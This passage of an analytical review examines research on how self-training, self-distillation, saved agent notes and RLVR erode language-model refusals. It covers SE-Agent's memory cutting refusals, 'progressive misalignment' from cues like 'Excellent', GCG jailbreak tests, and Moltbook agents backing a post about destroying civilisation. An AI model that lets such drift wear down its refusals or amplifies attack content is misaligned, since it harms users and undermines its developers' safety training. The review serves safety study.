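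This may explain part of the decline on the question benchmarks, but it fits the RedCode-Gen results poorly. Under the judge's instructions, a reply counts as a refusal only if it clearly declines. Before self-training, each of the two coder models refused about 50 of the 160 requests. Afterwards, one refused one request and the other refused eight. The models therefore had some refusal behaviour before self-training, which they may have picked up from conversations with AI assistants in their pretraining text.

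AgentGen and SEAgent provide some further support, because their starting models had received training beyond pretraining. But Shao and colleagues tested only one model for each method, and AgentGen's training on worked examples is close to ordinary fine-tuning. Running Absolute Zero on an instruction-tuned model would have answered the objection much more directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues started from models that refuse and found that compliance can rise over repeated rounds of self-distillation.

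### Losing refusals without changing the weights

A model can also refuse less often when its weights haven't changed. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent separate from SEAgent, using Qwen3-Coder 480B, a much larger, instruction-tuned model. The agent worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and saved notes on strategies that had helped. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, a larger fall than any in the table, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and not rules brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9%. Deleting the notes should reverse the fall easily, since the model itself is unchanged. We also can't be sure that the strategies caused the fall, because the new prompt was longer and encouraged the model to learn from past successes. The study didn't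 compare it with an equally long prompt containing irrelevant text.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object that Shao and colleagues show an overall decline without tracing failures to particular self-updates. Their own benchmark pairs an agent that can rewrite its instructions, memory or skills with an otherwise identical agent that can't. They count a failure only if the second agent stays safe and a judge model links the first agent's mistake to something it saved earlier. They found such failures with all three language models they tested. But they had repeatedly revised the tasks to find cases where only the first agent failed, so their results show that self-updates can cause failures, not how often this would happen in normal use.

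*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the role of saved skills by clearing everything else between sessions. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method, an unsafe procedure saved in one session caused harm during a harmless task in the next. These agents had first carried out unsafe tasks, whereas SE-Agent had only fixed ordinary software.

### The argument that closed loops must lose safety

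Wang and colleagues argue that if a society of AI agents continuously improves itself in complete isolation from people, its safety must decline. Their argument has two parts, one about information and one about rare behaviour.

They begin with an ideal distribution, written π\*, which gives every possible text the probability it should have by human safety standards. Nobody can write this distribution down, but it provides something to measure the agents against. Let Θₜ stand for the weights of all the agents after t rounds. The system is isolated if human standards affect its next state only through its current one:

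$$\pi^* \to \Theta_t \to \Theta_{t+1}$$

Each arrow means that one thing influences the next. Absolute Zero comes close to this kind of isolation, since its main outside check is Python. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \leq I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information the weights contain about human standards. The inequality means that this amount can only stay the same or fall. Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy may lose more of the original page, but it can't recover a line that the first copy missed.

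The second part is about how the system might lose what it started with. In each round, the agents generate N texts and then train to imitate them. If a type of text has probability p, the chance that a round contains no example of it is (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose one text in 10,000 is a refusal to explain how to make a particular poison, and each round produces 10,000 texts. About 37% of rounds will contain no such refusal. If the refusals become ten times rarer, about 90% will contain none.

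Missing a round doesn't by itself make a behaviour less likely. Wang and colleagues therefore add an assumption, which they call locality of maintenance. If neither a behaviour A nor anything close to it appears in a round's data, they assume that its expected probability afterwards satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(A)] \leq (1-\eta)\,P_t(A) + r_N$$

where η is a constant between 0 and 1 and r_N is a remainder term. With η at 0.1 and no remainder, ten missed rounds in a row would reduce the behaviour to at most 35% of its original probability, on average.

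Their theorem applies to a safe behaviour that the ideal distribution includes reasonably often but the agents have almost stopped producing. This means the agents give it and everything close to it a combined probability of no more than about 1/N. Under the locality assumption, the behaviour then tends to become rarer still, and the agents move further from the ideal. They measure this distance as a KL divergence from π\*, not from the model's starting behaviour. The lost probability may go to unsafe texts or to other safe texts. In the second case, the agents could end up giving the same stock refusal to every worrying request. Wang and colleagues would count this as a decline in safety, though it would not lower scores on a benchmark like HarmBench.

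### Twenty rounds with Qwen3 8B

Wang and colleagues also ran two small experiments, each lasting 20 rounds, with agents built on Qwen3 8B. In the first, one agent wrote questions, another learned to answer them through reinforcement learning, and the results were used to update both. In the second, agents discussed topics and saved summaries in memory.

After each round, the researchers tested the agents on 50 harmful requests using GCG, a jailbreak that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the request. They also tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. As the reinforcement-learning system trained, the attack succeeded more often, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and truthfulness fell. The memory system lost resistance to jailbreaks more slowly but lost truthfulness faster.

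These results agree with the prediction, and unlike the Absolute Zero models, Qwen3 8B had already been through safety training. But they provide little evidence about ordinary refusals, since a starting score of 3.6 means the jailbreak was already working well. More importantly, the experiment can't show that isolation caused the decline, because it had no comparison system that received some outside feedback. The researchers also didn't measure whether safe behaviours were disappearing from the training data, which is the process their theorem describes.

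### Where the argument falls short

The inequality limits what the agents can learn about human standards, but it doesn't mean they must behave worse. If they stop changing, they lose no information. They could even become safer without new information from people, as Millidge's argument suggests. For example, suppose a model correctly recognises 95% of harmful requests but complies with half of all harmful requests. If it trained itself to refuse every request it recognised as harmful, its compliance rate could fall from 50% to 5%.

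Mutual information is also a strange measure of safety. An agent that always did the opposite of what people wanted would reveal as much about human standards as one that always did what they wanted. The measure also only makes sense if human standards are treated as uncertain, with several possible versions of π\*. If π\* is one fixed distribution, the mutual information is zero from the start and can't fall.

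The theorem has a different problem. It applies only after much of the damage has happened, when the agents' outputs have become so concentrated that some safe behaviours are nearly gone. Wang and colleagues don't prove that every isolated system reaches this stage, and in their corollary they claim only that isolated systems "typically" degrade. They also assume that agents learn by imitating their own samples, but the agents in their first experiment learned from rewards.

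The theorem depends mostly on its locality assumption, which seems doubtful for language models. A model trained only on sums may still refuse harmful requests afterwards. The Absolute Zero results don't fit the assumption very well either. The models practised code and never needed to refuse anything, yet most of their answers to HarmBench remained safe. Refusals fell most for malicious coding requests, which closely resemble the practice exercises. The models may have learned to respond to any programming request with code, including those they would previously have refused. That would be a real loss of safety, but it would come from practising similar tasks rather than from not practising refusal.

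### What Moltbook adds

Wang and colleagues illustrate their theory with Moltbook, a website like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. They describe agents inventing a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, supporting a post about destroying human civilisation and repeating the same compliment under unrelated posts. They interpret these as signs of what happens when agents interact without human correction.

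But Moltbook is not isolated from people. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were running many of the agents interactively. About 14% of the accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting identical content. Moltbook is also not a self-training loop, because posting on the site doesn't change an agent's weights. An agent may follow an earlier post because the post is in its prompt, as SE-Agent followed its notes, and then behave normally elsewhere.

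The selection of examples matters too. Using keywords, Zhang and colleagues counted 13,644 Moltbook posts favourable to humans and 646 hostile ones. But they also found that posts containing attacks or manipulation received about six times the average score of other posts. A future training loop that used such votes as rewards could teach agents bad behaviour, though Moltbook wasn't training them.

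Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, tested what happens when a model trains on this material. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on about 232,000 Moltbook posts and, separately, on the same number of Reddit posts. At the strongest training setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 36.6% to 18.7% with Moltbook and to 21.4% with Reddit. At the middle setting, a judge model's alignment score for the answers fell from 93 out of 100 to 80 with Moltbook and to 75 with Reddit, though both estimates were very uncertain. The Reddit posts did about as much damage as the Moltbook posts, so these results don't show that text written by agents is especially harmful.

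Wang and colleagues suggest ways to break the isolation their theorem requires, including an outside check on training data, a regular supply of real-world data, and a return to an earlier version of the model when safety declines. They did not test whether these precautions would work, but all are fairly ordinary, and a developer could use any of them without giving up self-training.

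## Self-distillation that starts from safe answers and ends in unsafe ones

The Absolute Zero models that Shao and colleagues tested started as base models, so they may have rarely refused harmful requests even before the training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. They trained each model on its own answers to 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially answered safely. Within 120 updates, both models complied with more than 90% of the harmful requests on SORRY-Bench. The researchers call this gradual rise in compliance *progressive misalignment*.

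### Student, teacher and hint

The student sees only the request, x, and learns to answer as the same model would if it also saw a hint, f. The hint normally contains something useful, but in this experiment it was usually a short remark like "Excellent", which gives no information about how to answer.

In the *on-policy* version, the student writes the answer. The hint arrives afterwards, like a user's reaction, and the teacher works out how probable each token would have been in light of it. Training then reduces

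$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here y is the answer and y with the subscript <t is the part of it before token t. The formula sums the KL divergence between student and teacher over every token. The bar marks the teacher's probabilities, which training holds fixed during each update. Otherwise, the teacher could move towards the student, and the two could agree by ignoring the hint.

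In the *off-policy* version, the hint comes before the answer and the teacher does the writing:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The teacher and student have also swapped places inside the KL divergence, which affects how quickly the student picks up unusual tokens.

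Both losses compare the full set of probabilities at each token, including those of words the model didn't write. Training on a good refusal can therefore still make the student slightly more likely to start its answer some other way.

### Two rounds

Suppose a user asks how to get into someone else's account. The model begins with something other than its usual "I'm sorry" 1% of the time without a hint and 2% of the time with "Excellent" added.

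In the first round, the teacher sees the request and the hint and almost certainly writes a refusal. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities, so its chance of an unusual opening without the hint rises to 2%. In the second round, the updated model becomes the teacher. If the hint still doubles the odds of an unusual opening, the teacher uses one about 4% of the time, and the student learns to do the same without the hint.

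If the odds start at o₀ and the hint multiplies them by c each time, then after n rounds they are

$$o_n = c^n o_0$$

When c is 2, the unusual openings pass 50% after seven rounds and reach 91% after ten. If the original model had remained the teacher, the student would have stopped at 2%. A hint that made refusals more likely would have a c below 1, so more rounds would make the model safer.

These numbers are invented. In real training, one update moves the student only part of the way toward the teacher, and the hint's effect may change as the model does. But the example shows why the teacher has to keep changing for a tiny shift to become a large one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the teacher after every update, and each update used one request and one newly written answer.

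### From 31% to 97%

GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the 20 requests, which cover weapons, violence, crime, hacking and self-harm and include some attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. Qwen3 refused 19 of them outright, usually in one sentence. Phi-4 more often changed the subject, for example by explaining how to protect one's own accounts. One of Phi-4's answers declined to help make a weapon but then discussed household objects for self-defence, so calling these answers "safe" is a slight overstatement.

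The researchers used three fixed hints, which they call cues. Two were harmless: "Excellent" and "I like Owls". Before any training, adding either one to a request left the models' compliance the same or lowered it. The third, "Do not help with my request", was a control that should make the models safer.

After off-policy training with "Excellent", compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. With "I like Owls", Phi-4 reached 89%. On-policy training had smaller but still large effects. Compliance reached between 47% and 57% with "Excellent", and 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". The two harmless cues also raised scores on StrongREJECT, which accounts for how useful the harmful answer is. The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same.

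These figures show roughly the worst point in each run. The researchers tested saved versions of each model on 151 questions set aside from the two benchmarks, discarded any version that produced nonsense more than 5% of the time, and reported the remaining version with the highest combined compliance and harmfulness scores. A developer who stopped training at another point could see a much smaller rise. The researchers selected the control cue's results the same way, and even its worst version was at most slightly less safe than the original model.

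The difference between the two kinds of training is harder to interpret. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, analysed how the order of the two models inside the KL divergence affects learning. With the teacher first, as in the off-policy loss, tokens the student rarely uses gain probability much faster. Suppose the student opens with a particular word once in 1,000 answers and the teacher once in 20. By their formulas, the off-policy order pushes the student towards that word about 12 times as hard as the on-policy order. This could explain why off-policy training did more damage, since compliant openings are rare in a model that refuses. But the off-policy runs also used a learning rate (the size of each update) three to five times as high, and the on-policy runs lasted many more updates, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these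 differences.

### Users who praise refusals

A developer is unlikely to tell a model "I like Owls" hundreds of times, so the researchers also tried varied feedback from a user simulated by Qwen3 8B. One version of the user was an enthusiastic learner, and the other valued practical answers. In on-policy training, the user praised something about each answer. In off-policy training, it stated a preference about style before the answer. The researchers instructed both users to accept refusals and never ask for an exception. After an early refusal, for instance, the learner thanked the model for its clear and firm response.

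Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. The enthusiastic learner's feedback raised the StrongREJECT score from about 11% to 41%.

This is more realistic than a fixed cue, but the researchers acknowledge that the simulated user in on-policy training had to be positive about whatever the model wrote. It would therefore praise an unsafe answer as readily as a refusal, and it never corrected the model once its answers started going wrong. At least some real users would object if they asked a harmless question and got an alarming answer, though people who wanted a harmful answer would not.

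### Larger models changed more

The researchers repeated off-policy training with "Excellent" on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model became slightly safer, and the increase in compliance grew with model size. At 32 billion parameters, SORRY-Bench compliance rose by 64 percentage points and the StrongREJECT score by 65.

They suggest that larger models make better use of their prompts, so adding a cue changes their probabilities more and gives the student more to learn. Work on self-distillation for useful purposes supports the first half of this explanation. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* also reports larger gains for larger models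 on programming problems.

The limited range of the scores may explain part of the trend. The smaller models complied with more harmful requests before training, so their scores had less room to rise. SORRY-Bench also leaves little room for growth at the top of the range, because the 14-billion-parameter model had already reached 97%.

### Why a small shift might grow

Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens and that repeated training amplifies this change. They compared the trained models with the original at each position in answers to SORRY-Bench. The difference grew during training and was largest in the first few tokens, which fits earlier findings that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. This is only weak evidence for their explanation. The first words largely determine whether a model refuses or complies,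 so almost any training that removed refusals would probably produce the same pattern.

Their better evidence comes from experiments without the repetition. They fine-tuned the original models on a fixed set of 20 safe answers, and compliance fell slightly. They also ran off-policy self-distillation with the original model as a permanent teacher, and compliance didn't rise. These results rule out hidden harm in the first answers as a sufficient explanation. They also suggest that the teacher has to change, at least when the cue is "Excellent".

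The hypothesis fits less well with the finding that the harmless cues initially left compliance the same or lowered it, because amplifying that effect should not have made the models less safe. Perhaps the cues first make the model try openings that still lead to refusals, and it complies only after the openings have changed further. This is consistent with the results, but nobody has shown it.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a tendency to give harmful advice, then trained each new model on text from the previous one. When each round started from the original weights, the traits usually stayed the same or faded. In one set of 270 runs on free-form documents, only 12 showed a clear increase. The traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept the updated weights from round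 to round and trained the model to prefer its recent answers to the original model's answers.

Progressive misalignment fits this pattern, because the weights carry over from one update to the next. However, Roe and colleagues introduced the trait themselves at the start, while Qwen3 and Phi-4 initially answered the training requests safely. Roe and colleagues also didn't test refusals, so we can't tell from their mostly reassuring result how often harmless cues weaken refusals.

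Developers may already avoid the riskiest kind of teacher, one that simply follows the student, because it performs worse. On programming problems, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* found that such a teacher reached 36.1% accuracy before training eventually broke down, while a frozen teacher reached 48.8%. Two teachers that changed more slowly than the student did slightly better. A running average of past students reached 49.3%, and a mixture with the original model reached 50.6%. A slow-moving teacher might only delay progressive misalignment, while a mixture that always includes the original model might limit it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested only a frozen teacher and one that simply follows the student.

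### Training on harmless requests

The main experiment used only harmful requests, which most developers wouldn't use to train a model for maths or coding. The researchers report that in early trials, randomly generated harmless requests did not cause misalignment. They then mixed harmful requests with random harmless ones, such as a question about how many days a leap year has. They also used an already misaligned model to search a larger collection of harmless requests for those most likely to make the model comply with harmful ones. Finally, they trained on the 20 harmless requests that the search ranked as least risky. The cue was "Excellent" in every case, and the table gives compliance on SORRY-Bench.

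| Training requests | Qwen3 off-policy | Qwen3 on-policy | Phi-4 off-policy | Phi-4 on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |
| Harmless, ranked most risky | 83% | 53% | 70% | 70% |
| Harmless, ranked least risky | 28% | 23% | 55% | 47% |

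Five harmful requests out of 20 were enough to raise compliance sharply in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Qwen3 became safer. The mixtures don't reliably show how many harmful requests are too many, because the researchers didn't use the same training settings throughout. Phi-4's on-policy mixtures made it less safe than on-policy training on harmful requests alone did, probably because some of them used much larger updates.

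The most surprising result is that compliance with harmful requests rose after self-distillation on harmless requests alone, but this came from a deliberate search for unsafe behavior that itself needed harmful requests and an unsafe model. The answers were also less dangerous than the SORRY-Bench results suggest. Off-policy, Qwen3 reached 83% compliance on SORRY-Bench but scored only 24% on StrongREJECT. On-policy, its StrongREJECT score showed no statistically significant rise.

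The bottom row is more worrying because Phi-4's compliance roughly doubled after training on the harmless requests that were supposed to be the safest. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim, given without figures, that random harmless requests caused no problem. Random requests may be safer for Qwen3 than for Phi-4, or the early trials may have been too short or gentle to reveal the effect. Testing random requests on several models with matched settings would matter more for ordinary developers than the search did.

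### Learning from real users

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues used a similar method to improve models, with the user's next message as the hint. For example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Given this complaint, the teacher assigns the unnecessary words a lower probability, and the student learns to leave them out.

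They trained four models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 such follow-ups. Qwen3 8B improved on all five scores in the main comparison. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to ordinary requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its accuracy in following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding requests.

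The paper calls this an improvement in alignment, but its tests mostly measure helpfulness, and none measures how the models respond to harmful requests. The results therefore don't conflict with those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, since a model could win more comparisons on ordinary requests while refusing fewer harmful ones.

Real conversations may do less damage. More than half of those in the dataset showed some dissatisfaction, whereas the simulated users in the misalignment experiment only gave praise. Real messages also vary. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that an unrelated follow-up, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, barely changed the teacher's probabilities. "I like Owls" is just as unrelated, but the model saw it after every answer. Any small effect it had could build up over hundreds of repetitions, whereas small effects from thousands of different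 messages might cancel out.

The method does adapt quickly when feedback is consistent. In another experiment, a simulated user wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly answers. After only 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's style to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit this to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from an attack. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt. Self-distillation can also make models safer, as Erichson and Dong (2026) showed in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, using a safety prompt and a frozen teacher.

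### Would training for capability do the same?

Qwen3 and Phi-4 became much less safe without getting worse at school maths or at following instructions. A developer who checked only those abilities would have seen nothing wrong. The models remained fluent, capable and willing to help with harmful requests until much longer training broke them, and they began repeating the cue or writing other nonsense.

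But the models weren't becoming more capable either, since twenty requests followed by "Excellent" contain nothing that would make a model better at maths. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether self-distillation on coding problems would also erode safety. With useful hints, the teacher's probabilities should shift mainly towards better code. That shift might have little to do with refusals, or it might affect them as a side effect.

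It is also unclear how well self-distillation improves reasoning. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the programming gains reported in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, which trained and tested models on the same problems, with some of the checks held back. When they tested three models on new problems, scores fell by 0.5 to 9.9 points after self-distillation, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised them by 2.6 to 4.9.

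They also found that training Qwen3 8B by self-distillation on a single science subject lowered its average accuracy in other areas by between 7 and 17 points, depending on the subject, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it by about one point. If self-distillation on one subject can affect a model's performance in others, it could plausibly affect refusals too. However, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* found only a small loss on general tests after training on code, from an average of 43.5% to 42.4%, and ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse. Running SORRY-Bench on the models from both studies before and after training would be an easy way to check whether their refusals changed as well.

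## The view that training on checkable tasks leaves safety unchanged

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on checkable rewards (RLVR) can improve a model's reasoning while leaving its safety roughly unchanged. It supports this with a mathematical argument and tests of six models before and after RLVR. Some researchers had concluded instead that better task performance must reduce safety, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

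None of the six models wrote its own problems, so the study is evidence about the kind of reward Absolute Zero uses, but not about models that write their own problems. It also doesn't cover majority-vote rewards like TTRL's, which can reward wrong answers.

### Why refusals might survive

Cho and colleagues treat answering as two steps. The model first picks a path, meaning a general way of responding, such as refusing or working through the problem. It then writes the words. They assume that each path r has a fixed chance g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. With a KL penalty of strength β, training then reweights the paths just as it would reweight single answers:

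$$p^*(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here p_ref is the path's probability before training, and Z(x) rescales the new probabilities so that they sum to 1. Training multiplies each path's probability by a factor proportional to its weight, w(r) = exp(g(r)/β).

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and answers it 10% of the time. If refusing and answering earn the same reward, they get the same weight, the rescaling cancels it out, and refusal stays at 90%. Now suppose that answering earns one point and refusing earns nothing. With β at 1, the weight for answering is about 2.72, and the new probability of refusal is

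$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 2.72} \approx 0.77$$

With β at 0.5, the weight is about 7.39 and refusal falls to 55%.

The general result is that the change in average safety depends on how safety and the reward weight vary together:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance and the average weight on the right are those of the starting model. The paper's theorem states this as an upper limit on the size of the change, but its proof shows the two sides are equal. A negative covariance means the paths with the highest rewards tend to be less safe. In the example with β at 1, the covariance is about −0.155 and the average weight is 1.17, so safety changes by −0.13, from 0.90 to 0.77.

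If safety and reward are independent, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change, whatever the value of β. Cho and colleagues think a well-designed checkable reward can make them independent by giving zero outside its task. A maths checker has no correct answer to compare with a bomb recipe, so it gives zero to both the recipe and a refusal. They say rewards learned from human preferences make it much harder to separate safety from task performance.

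### Six models before and after

The six RLVR models all came from the Qwen2.5 family. Five were trained on maths and one on code. For comparison, Cho and colleagues included two models trained on maths with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate written solutions. They gave every model, and the model it started from, the same 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, with 1,000 coming from I-BeaverTails. HarmBench's judge classified each reply as harmful or not, and a second judge scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

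On average, the harmfulness rate fell by 0.032 after RLVR, or about three fewer harmful replies per 100 prompts, and rose by 0.248 after supervised fine-tuning. The average score barely changed after RLVR (−0.02) and rose by 0.83 after supervised fine-tuning.

The averages leave out a lot of detail. The last column of the table below combines the results from all five collections, weighted by number of prompts. GRPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning algorithms.

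| Starting model | Training | Harmful replies on I-BeaverTails | Change over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLVR, maths | 26.1% → 28.2% | +2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% → 52.6% | −8.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% → 38.0% | −20.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% → 14.9% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.3% → 17.1% | +2.3 points |
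| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.9% → 15.7% | +4.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% | +15.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% | +34.3 points |

The average fall after RLVR comes entirely from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a base model that gave harmful replies to most of the prompts. The other four models all got slightly worse, by 2.4 points on average. Most of these rises are small enough to be chance, but the 32-billion-parameter model's rise on I-BeaverTails, from 99 to 157 harmful replies out of 1,000, is too large for that. Its results on the four smaller collections hardly changed. The significance test couldn't have revealed any of this, because it checked only whether harm had increased on average across all six models.

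It's also doubtful that the maths model became more cautious. After REINFORCE++ training, its rate of harmful replies on I-BeaverTails fell by almost 25 points, but the second judge's score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. A model that had learned to refuse should have improved on both measures. HarmBench's judge doesn't count vague or very short replies as harmful, so perhaps the model's harmful answers just became less complete.

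Shao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about self-training, but the two studies' measurements are fairly close where they overlap. Both tested Qwen2.5 7B. Its harmful replies on HarmBench rose by 4.5 points after Absolute Zero, and in this study they rose by 2.6 points across the five collections after maths training. Shao and colleagues describe their small rise as a decline in safety, whereas this study reports no change after averaging its small rise with other results.

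The two supervised models started from the same 32-billion-parameter model as one of the RLVR runs, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the pooled averages. The harmfulness rate rose by 4 points after RLVR and by 15 and 34 points after supervised fine-tuning. This result, the paper's best, shows that a model can go through RLVR and keep most of its refusals, and that some common ways of teaching reasoning increase harmfulness far more.

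All of these rates depend on an unusual prompt. The researchers left out the models' normal chat formatting and began each reply with "Let's think step by step." They found that the wording of this template affected the harmfulness scores. They also tested no harmless requests, so the results don't show whether any model became more or less likely to over-refuse.

### How much did the models learn?

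A training run that changes a model very little will tend to preserve its safety, so it matters how much the models improved at maths. The instruction-tuned models barely improved. After RLVR, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 81.6% to 82.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 13.3% to 16.7% on AIME 2024, which is one more correct answer out of 30. The smaller instruction-tuned model lost a point on MATH500 and got two more problems right on AIME. The two supervised models, by contrast, reached 93.2% and 91.6% on MATH500 and 60.0% and 53.3% on AIME.

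RLVR produced large gains in the base models, but these models had never had refusal training. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500, and Qwen2.5-Math 7B rose from 63.6% to 80.2% with GRPO.

So the evidence that RLVR improves reasoning and the evidence that it preserves safety training come from different models. Models that often refused requests before RLVR improved little at reasoning, and the large improvements came in models that seldom refused to begin with. The coding model may be an exception, but Cho and colleagues report no accuracy figures for it. A long RLVR run on an instruction-tuned model would settle the matter if it produced a large improvement in reasoning.

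### One prompt at a time

The theorem gives the best path probabilities for each prompt separately, as if training on one prompt could not change the model's responses to others. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so maths training can also affect how it responds to harmful requests. Because that training includes no harmful requests, the formula doesn't determine what happens to refusals.

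Suppose a single number in the model controls how readily it attempts an answer, and the model attempts 90% of maths problems and 10% of harmful requests. Attempts earn reward on maths, so training raises the 90% to 99%, which multiplies the odds of an attempt by 11. If the same number also governs harmful requests, training multiplies those odds by 11 too, and the model now answers about 55% of them. Refusals fall from 90% to about 45% even though the reward was the same for refusing and complying, which is the theorem's condition for no change.

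In a real model, changes that help with maths might hardly affect refusals, and the experiments suggest that this is often so. But researchers have to measure the effect, because the theorem assumes there is none.

The theory also gives the KL penalty an important role, but the penalty in these experiments was tiny. Cho and colleagues set β at 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. With β at 0.0001, a path that is one percentage point more likely to succeed gains a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Such a weak penalty can't have done much to keep the models close to where they started. The researchers also stopped training early, which probably did more.

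Cho and colleagues offer a second limit for cases where safety and reward are not independent:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[s]\big| \leq \sqrt{\chi^2(p^* \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})}$$

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average squared proportional change in the paths' probabilities. In the worked example with β at 1, the limit on the change in safety is 0.44, while the true change is 0.13. With β at 0.5, the limit is 1.17 and the true change is 0.35. A limit of 1.17 gives no information, because safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1. As β shrinks towards the values in the experiments, the limit in this example approaches 3.

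Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that without a KL penalty, training that rewards only the final answer puts no limit on how far a model's written reasoning can drift from ordinary human language. Supervised fine-tuning does limit this drift, because it ties the model to a fixed set of texts. They were concerned with whether people will still be able to read a model's reasoning, and they didn't study refusals. But the same logic applies to any behaviour that the reward ignores, and real training, with the penalty's weight β at 0.0001, is close to having no penalty.

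Their proof shows that RLVR permits unlimited drift, not that RLVR causes it. Their result for supervised fine-tuning also doesn't show that fine-tuning protects refusals. The result assumes that the training data give every possible prompt some probability, but a real collection of maths solutions contains no requests for bomb recipes.

### The method or the data?

Cho and colleagues conclude that safety depends on whether the reward is verifiable. Their comparison can't establish this, because the supervised models differed from the RLVR models in more than the training method. OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from long pieces of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a model from another developer, while the RLVR models learned from their own answers. The supervised models also learned far more maths.

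Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, kept the method the same and changed the data. They fine-tuned three base models on about 20,000 maths problems with answers by Qwen3 32B. One copy of each model learned from the full answers, including long reasoning, and another learned from only the worked solutions in those answers. Attack success on harmful requests rose in both cases, but much more with the reasoning included. Models trained on the long reasoning often wrote justifications for complying, for instance that the request was educational. A rule-based detector found such justifications in 67% of their replies, compared with 31% for the models trained on solutions alone and 6% before training.

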